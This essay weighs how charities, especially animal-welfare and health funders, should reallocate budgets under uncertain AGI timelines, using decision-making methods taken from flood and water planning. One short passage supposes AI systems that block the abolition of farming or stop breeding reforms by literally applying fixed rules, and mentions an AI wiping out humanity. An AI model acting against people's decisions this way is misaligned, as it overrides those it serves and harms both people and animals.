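Max Taylor, an animal advocate, used to work towards ending factory farming and building a strong community of wild animal advocates by 2100. If there is a 50% chance of AGI within five to ten years, he thinks the goal should be closer to making sure, by 2030, that advanced AI and the people who control it are on the animals' side. He would focus less on the general public and more on decision-makers in places like the San Francisco Bay Area and Beijing. He worries that AI will make farming more "efficient" in ways that suit producers, for example by replacing cows with fish, which would mean farming many more animals for the same amount of food.

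Taylor would keep some work that helps if AGI comes late, and argues that most of his suggestions are useful whenever it arrives. Good relationships with AI companies, for example, will still be valuable in twenty years. His argument is partly right, but it doesn't settle how much to spend on those relationships. A fund that expected AGI in 2060 would not prioritize them over getting hens out of cages by 2030.

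Harris objects most of all to carrying on as before without asking whether AI changes anything. He sets out several alternatives, which involve either getting results sooner or preparing for the change. An advocate who thinks nobody can predict or influence the transition should look for work that helps animals almost at once, such as the Shrimp Welfare Project's work with farmers to make slaughter more humane. Grilo estimates that a donation to the project starts to help after about 1.6 years, when a farm has a working stunner. If the impact lasts ten years, ignoring benefits more than ten years from now removes only 16% of the total, but ignoring those more than five years from now removes 66%.

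According to one comparison posted under Šimčikas's estimate, this shrimp work has also done 39 times as much good per dollar as Anima's future work in Poland is expected to do. That figure depends on guesses about how much shrimps suffer, and the error in those guesses could be far larger than any discount for AI. A fund that trusted the guesses would already prefer the shrimp work, whatever its AI timelines.

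Harris is least optimistic about concentrating on quick results. Doing so could leave factory farming in place when transformative AI arrives, and he thinks ending it before then matters far more for the long run. He is more interested in preparation. Advocates could fight bans on cultivated meat now, so people can buy it if AI makes it cheap. They could also save money, learn about AI, or move into work on AI safety or the welfare of AI systems.

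Dickens thinks much of this planning is for a future that can't happen. In his view, the only plausible outcomes are that AI progress slows down or that superintelligent AI changes the world so thoroughly that factory farming doesn't survive. He argues that AGI could do everyone's job, including the lobbyist's and the campaigner's, so there is no reason to assume, as advocates often do, that regulators and farm lobbies will carry on as they do in 2026 while AI speeds up research on cultivated meat. He isn't against ordinary campaigns that would be useful if AI progress stalled. He suspects, without much confidence, that the best way to influence the transition itself is to campaign for a pause in AI development.

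Dickens is right that a plan shouldn't assume AI will revolutionize the laboratory and change little else. But the work on weak links gives good reason to expect a perhaps long middle period in which AI has transformed some kinds of work and not others. AI could become excellent at designing cell cultures years before it could run a food regulator, and an economy growing at 10% a year would still have supermarkets and farm lobbies. A European ban on cultivated meat, which Harris mentions as a possibility, could do a lot of damage in those years even if nobody enforced it afterwards.

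One reply to Dickens is that his argument supports the opposite conclusion. If the world after AGI will be so strange, advocates probably can't do much now to improve it for animals, and most of their influence lies in the futures where things stay fairly normal. This argument about leverage explains how someone could think a radical transition likely and still spend most of their money helping hens.

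### Teaching AI to care about animals

Taylor and Harris both want advocates to influence what AI systems value. A developer could mention animals in the document that describes how its models should behave, for example by writing "sentient beings" in some places where it now writes "humans". Advocates could write training texts that show concern for animals, or tests of how models respond to questions about them.

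These methods can change today's models, but the changes may not last until AI is powerful enough to affect farming. Vaintrob and West give two reasons why they might last. Companies may keep using similar documents and tests out of habit, and they already use current models to produce training data for later ones. But companies could also adopt completely different training methods, or remove an instruction that annoys customers, such as those who want a veal recipe. A long-term commitment from a developer would therefore be worth more than a change to one model.

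Even lasting values might make little difference. Today, a farmer who cares about animals still has to compete with farmers who don't, and AI systems that run businesses could face the same pressure. People might also keep the important decisions for themselves.

The values could even backfire. If developers teach AI systems detailed rules about how farms should treat hens, the systems might keep farms going so that they can apply the rules, even when something cheaper would otherwise have replaced farming. One reader imagined an AI that aimed to reduce the suffering of farmed animals and blocked the abolition of farming because it couldn't pursue that goal without farms. Dickens replied that an AI capable of misreading its instructions so badly would almost certainly wipe out humanity anyway.

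West had a more realistic example. The Universal Declaration of the Rights of Mother Earth says that every being has a right not to have its genetic structure modified in ways that threaten its integrity or healthy functioning. An AI that treated this seemingly animal-friendly rule as permanent might stop people from breeding farm animals that feel less pain. It could do this by following the rule exactly as written.

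Harris adds that, more immediately, models that lecture users about meat could cause a public backlash, and clumsy campaigns could alienate the AI researchers whose help advocates need. *Animals in AI-transformed futures* suggests first building credibility in the technology world by presenting animal welfare as a professional, nonpartisan cause. It warns that this approach helps only if powerful AI keeps human values and those values don't favour the wrong animals.

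These objections are good reasons to teach AI systems general concern for others and the ability to revise their views, rather than specific rules about hens. Vaintrob and West also prefer general values. They think animal-friendly values are probably good on balance, but less obviously so than many advocates assume.

Work specifically on animals is worth less if AI that serves people well would also treat animals well. In March 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum held *AGI & Animals Debate Week* on the statement "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll go well for animals." According to one participant in *AGI & Animals* (2026), the final vote showed a slight majority against the statement and a great deal of uncertainty. People who agree with the statement can help animals by working on ordinary AI safety, while those who disagree have a reason to focus on animals but still need a method that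 will last.

### The fund's revised portfolio

The fund can now work out how much value each project would lose if the transition came early. Suppose pledges help animals from year 4 to year 19, after which companies would have changed anyway. Laws help from year 7 to year 27, and alternative proteins and movement building help from year 10 to year 40. Suppose also that every benefit ends when the transition starts.

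The table compares two of the earlier forecasts of when the transition starts: the fast one and the one in which AI's effects spread slowly. The last column shows how much value would count under the ten-year rule.

| Project | Value left, fast forecast | Value left, slow spread | Value left, ten-year rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledges | 52% | 92% | 40% |
| Laws | 42% | 86% | 15% |
| Alternative proteins and movement building | 36% | 79% | 0% |

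The ten-year rule reduces the estimated value of work more than even the fast forecast does, especially for slow work. A fund that followed the rule would stop paying for movement building, even though that work keeps more than a third of its value under the fast forecast.

If each doubling of spending on a project adds about the same amount of good, the fund should multiply each project's current budget by the value left and then scale the results up so that they total $10 million. Under the fast forecast, this moves only about $700,000 from the other projects into pledges. All four projects pay off late, so the discount lowers the value of all of them and changes their order very little.

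The fund should also pay for some work to prepare for the transition, such as research on lock-ins and work with AI developers. Suppose it should spend $3 million on preparation, on top of the original $10 million, if the transition were certain to start before 2040. The fund multiplies the $3 million by the chance of a start before 2040, which is 60% under the fast forecast and 10% with slow spread. Then it scales down the whole budget, including preparation, to total $10 million.

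| Project | Now | Fast forecast | Slow spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledges | $4.0 million | $3.4 million | $4.1 million |
| Laws | $2.0 million | $1.4 million | $2.0 million |
| Alternative proteins | $2.0 million | $1.2 million | $1.8 million |
| Movement building | $2.0 million | $1.2 million | $1.8 million |
| Preparing for the transition | Nothing | $2.9 million | $0.3 million |

The fast column totals slightly more than $10 million because of rounding. The starting split would put about $1.5 million into preparation. The $3 million is a guess, and someone who agrees with the reply to Dickens would choose a much lower figure.

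The use of each budget should change more than its size. Under the fast forecast, the pledge money should go first to getting companies to meet overdue cage-free pledges and to quick changes such as stunners, before campaigns for new pledges. The budget for laws should include opposing bans on cultivated meat. In alternative proteins, the test of what limits progress suggests leaving some of the laboratory work to AI and paying for safety approvals and better relations with regulators. Movement building should favour people who can change jobs easily, such as a corporate campaigner who could also negotiate with an AI company.

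The fund would struggle to spend $2.9 million a year on preparation right away, since Vaintrob and West found so few projects that were ready. It could pay for several researchers and a few people with good contacts at AI developers, and save the rest. Saving the pledge money too would be a mistake, because the hens it could help are in cages now, though one commenter on Vaintrob and West's review thinks a donor with short timelines who cares about animals should invest now and give later, when it will be clearer what the world needs. With slow spread, the $300,000 would pay for two or three researchers, mainly to look for laws and agreements that could keep factory farming going after it had stopped making sense.

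## Deciding in advance what would change the plan

The animal fund would put $2.9 million a year into preparing for the transition under one forecast and $0.3 million under another. Board members who believe different forecasts could argue about the amount for years. They might make more progress by looking for a plan that does tolerably well under either forecast, and by agreeing now on what would make them change it.

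### Testing a plan in many futures

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed robust decision making for cases where people don't know, or can't agree on, how likely different futures are. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes four steps. Decision-makers first set out their goals, their options and what they are unsure about. Analysts then simulate a plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, and search the results for the conditions that make it fail. Finally, everyone compares ways to fix the weakness, and the cycle repeats until they settle on a plan. People using this method ask what someone would have to believe to prefer plan B to plan A, rather than what will happen.

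The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water agency in Southern California, used the method to check a 25-year plan it had written in 2005 without considering climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 futures. In about 120 of them, the plan cost at least 20% more than the agency had expected. Costs were high in the futures that combined much less rain, less of that rain soaking into the ground, and a larger than expected effect of climate change on imported water.

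RAND then tested the same plan with a review every five years, when the agency would measure the gap between expected supply and demand and act if it exceeded a set limit. That change alone reduced the number of expensive futures from about 120 to about 30. The agency chose a version that also expanded water recycling and the storage of surplus water early on, which left 25. Doing everything at once would have removed nearly all the expensive futures, but it would have been harder to carry out.

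These results come from a model, and failure in 25 of 200 futures doesn't mean a 12.5% chance of failure, because nobody claimed that the futures were equally likely. A charity also has a harder problem than a water agency, which can model its aquifers fairly well, because nobody has an equally good model of the transition. But a charity can borrow the idea that adding a simple rule for updating a plan may do more good than improving the original plan.

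### Fixing the dates for switching

Adaptive policy pathways, which Marjolijn Haasnoot and other Dutch researchers developed for water management, put more weight on when to switch. Planners ask under what conditions their present policy will stop meeting its goals. They list the actions that could replace it, arrange them in possible sequences, and check whether any early action would rule out a later one. They then work back from the point of failure:

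latest date to decide = date the policy fails − lead time of the next action

Planners also choose signs to watch and the value of each that should prompt a decision. Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt to uncertain climate change*, stress that the sign has to appear before the deadline for deciding, which may be decades before the failure.

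London plans its flood defences this way. The Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* explains that the agency checks its indicators every five years and reviews the whole plan every ten. Sea levels had risen about as fast as the original plan assumed, according to Climate London's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023), so the Thames Barrier still didn't need replacing until 2070. But operators were closing the barrier more often, which suggested the defences upstream might need raising sooner. The agency moved the deadline for raising them from 2065 to 2050.

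Some dates changed even though there was no new sign of danger from the river. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* explains that the agency now wants to choose the barrier's replacement by 2040 instead of 2050, to leave enough time for planning and approval. The agency also raised the planning time for defences downstream from 5 years to between 10 and 15. The planners had been roughly right about the sea but had underestimated how much time they would need to prepare. Charities that study AI forecasts closely but guess their own lead times could easily make the same mistake.

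Organisations often find such plans hard to carry out. Haasnoot et al. (2024) reviewed 238 papers on adaptive pathways and found that only 18 identified signs to watch and 13 set values that would trigger action. Few organisations have fully implemented the pathways they drew up, partly because laws and budgets assume a fixed plan. Flexibility can also be unwelcome to the people it affects. Residents near New Zealand's Hutt River asked for an early move away from the river because money was available then and might not be later. A clinic that depends on one funder might feel the same way about a grant that can change every year.

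### Three plans and three futures

Suppose the imaginary health foundation is choosing between three plans. It could continue its health programmes unchanged, close them and spend everything on preparing for the transition, or put a third of its money into preparation. The table scores the good each plan would do, and a point means the same amount of good in every future. Regret, in brackets, is the difference between a plan's score and the best score available in that future. (All the scores are made up.)

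| Plan | Transition by 2030 | Transition in the 2040s | No transition | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 30 (70) | 60 (5) | 100 (0) | 70 |
| Fully shifted to AI | 100 (0) | 50 (15) | 10 (90) | 90 |
| Mixed | 55 (45) | 65 (0) | 70 (30) | 45 |

The fully shifted plan does best if the transition comes early, when few others are prepared. By the 2040s, much of what it paid for would be out of date. The mixed plan does best if the transition comes in the 2040s, because the first grants for preparation are the most useful.

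The next table applies several decision rules. Some of them use probabilities, and these count any transition after 2030 as one in the 2040s.

| Rule | Plan selected |
|---|---|
| Highest average under the starting split (7%, 68%, 25%) | Unchanged (68 points, against 66 for mixed) |
| Highest average under the fast forecast (15%, 66%, 19%) | Mixed (64 points, against 63 for unchanged) |
| Highest average if an early transition is likely (60%, 30%, 10%) | Fully shifted (76 points, against 60 for mixed) |
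| Best result in the worst future | Mixed (55 points) |
| Smallest greatest regret | Mixed (45 points) |
| At least 50 points in every future | Mixed |

If the board's members agree on a 25% chance that the transition never comes, the best plan on average depends on how likely they think a transition by 2030 is. The unchanged plan is best if that chance is below about 19%, the mixed plan if it is between 19% and 44%, and the fully shifted plan if it is higher. Two members who put the chance at 20% and 40% should therefore both vote for the mixed plan, even though they disagree a great deal about AI.

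The mixed plan does well under the rules that ignore probabilities, but that result depends on the scores. If splitting the staff left both teams too small to be useful, so that the mixed plan scored only 25 in the early future, its greatest regret would be 75 and the regret rule would select the unchanged plan. If preparation were worth more than 145 points in the early future, the regret rule would select the fully shifted plan, however unlikely that future was. Someone who thinks the foundation could help to prevent extinction will probably value preparation at far more than 145 points.

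Another flaw of the regret rule is that it can make a board switch plans because of an option it would never take. Suppose someone proposes a gamble that scores 150 if the transition comes by 2030 and zero otherwise. The gamble's greatest regret is 100, so the rule rejects it. But adding it raises the mixed plan's greatest regret to 95, while the fully shifted plan's stays at 90, so the rule now selects the fully shifted plan instead of the mixed one. The rule is most useful for showing which future would make the board regret each plan most.

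A rule for switching back improves the mixed plan. Suppose the foundation will return the preparation money to health if certain signs haven't appeared by 2035, and this raises the mixed plan's score from 70 to 85 when there is no transition. The mixed plan's average under the starting split becomes 69, just above the unchanged plan's 68. The rule doesn't help in the early future, though. The foundation won't have time before 2030 to watch for signs and then build something new, so it has to pay now for anything it wants ready by then.

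### Choosing signs of growth

A sign is worth watching only if it could change the decision. Under the starting split, the mixed plan becomes better than the unchanged one when the board sees evidence that is about 2.3 times as likely if the transition will start by 2030 as if it won't. Justifying the full shift would take a ratio of eight. Most new AI models probably fall short of both ratios, because impressive models would also keep appearing in many futures where growth stays normal for decades.

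Haasnoot and her co-authors want signs that are measurable, appear in time, rarely give false alarms, convince the people who have to act, and fit how those people make decisions. *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies* (2019) adds that the set of signs should be complete but small. These aims conflict. Signs of a cause, such as a rising sea, tend to appear earlier than signs of its effects, such as flood damage, but the damage may be more convincing. Similarly, automated research could give an early warning of faster growth, but a finance ministry might believe only the productivity figures.

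| Sign | When it would show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Automation of research | Possibly years before growth rises | AI companies often measure it themselves, and software could race ahead while drug trials and factories don't |
| Investment | Often a year or more before the new equipment produces anything | A bubble raises it too, and construction counts as output even if nobody uses the building |
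| Firms' use of AI | As the work changes, plus a few months for the survey | A survey may count a firm that occasionally uses a chatbot the same as one that has automated a department |
| Measured productivity | Only after growth has changed | Recessions, revisions and the cost of reorganising work can hide a gain or create a false one |

A large jump in productivity growth would be detectable much sooner than a modest rise. Suppose productivity normally grows by 1.5% a year and that this rate typically varies by 1.5 percentage points from year to year. A jump to 10% would stand out within a year, but a rise to 2.5% would take about nine years to distinguish from the noise. Even then, as in Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation, planners might not be able to tell whether a growth explosion was coming.

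The early signs are more useful if planners look for them where weak links are likely. For research, that means tracking whether AI is shortening the whole path from an idea to an approved drug, and not just the time spent writing code. Investment in robots, factories and power stations would suggest broader growth than investment in data centres alone. Surveys of firms, clinics or ministries should measure how many hours of work AI does without anyone checking it.

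The board should also subtract every delay from its deadline. Suppose it wants a stronger drug regulator in place by 2036. If the work takes five years, the figures arrive a year late and the board needs six months to decide, then the change it is watching for has to start showing by the middle of 2029. Productivity would probably change too late, so the board has to base its decision on research or investment.

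Since the early signs are also the least reliable, they should prompt cheaper steps. The Dutch government's flood programme reacted to signs of a faster rise in sea level by paying for more research, without yet changing its plan. The health foundation could write down similar rules (the thresholds here are only examples):

- If independent assessors confirm that AI does most of the research at two leading developers, and business investment outside the technology industry grows by a quarter in two years, the foundation starts paying for clinical-trial sites.
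- If productivity growth in rich countries stays above 4% for two years, it stops funding new projects that pay off only after 15 years, unless the transition would make them more useful.
- If neither has happened by the end of 2034, it returns the preparation money to its health programmes.

Someone has to be responsible for watching the signs that would change the plan. In *Designing monitoring arrangements for collaborative learning about adaptation pathways*, Hermans, Haasnoot and colleagues (2017) ask who should monitor what, when and for whom. The Dutch programme assigned ten experts from several institutes to watch the signs, while a different group checks whether the existing plan is on course. A small charity can't afford that, but one large funder could pay a team to track the signs and publish its findings for everybody.

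### How these plans fail

An organisation that commits all its resources to an early transition needs a rule for when to change course if the transition doesn't come. Forecasts make a poor rule because new ones with new dates will keep appearing. A calendar date or a published statistic is harder to dispute. The organisation should also decide in advance where its money and staff would go, because after years on one plan it may no longer have the skills for other work.

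Specialists are the hardest resource to get back, and mission hedging, which can protect a foundation's money, won't bring back staff who have taken other jobs. Keeping a core team of malaria experts might cost the foundation $2 million a year, or $20 million over ten years. Suppose that rebuilding a lost team would take four years, and that the foundation's $30 million a year would do half as much good during that time. The loss would be equivalent to $60 million, so the foundation should keep the team if the chance of needing it is above one in three. The starting split gives a 63% chance of no transition before 2040, so the team looks like good value.

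People who choose their signs after seeing the results can find support for almost anything. If a board follows five unrelated signs, each with a 20% chance of a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one is 67%. Members can then cite whichever signs support their existing view on shifting to AI. The board can prevent much of this selective use by dating its list of signs and thresholds and showing it to someone outside the organisation. It may still revise the list when a survey changes its questions or a better measure appears, but it should do so before it sees the next result.

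Regular reviews don't help if they only confirm the plan. When the Dutch programme proposed watching for signs, some of those involved objected that it already reviewed its plans every six years. But reviewers can easily check only whether staff followed the plan, without asking whether it still makes sense. Even a good discussion of uncertainty doesn't always prevent this. In one case that Haasnoot et al. describe, planners came to understand the uncertainties better but then used them to justify a fixed plan, largely because they saw legal obstacles and had no experience of the alternative.

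Before each review, a board can write down how likely the review is to change the plan, then compare those estimates with what happens. If it gives each of five reviews an even chance and none changes the plan, the chance of that result was only about 3% if the estimates were right. It should then give the next review to someone who voted against the plan, and let part of the budget lapse unless the board votes to renew it.
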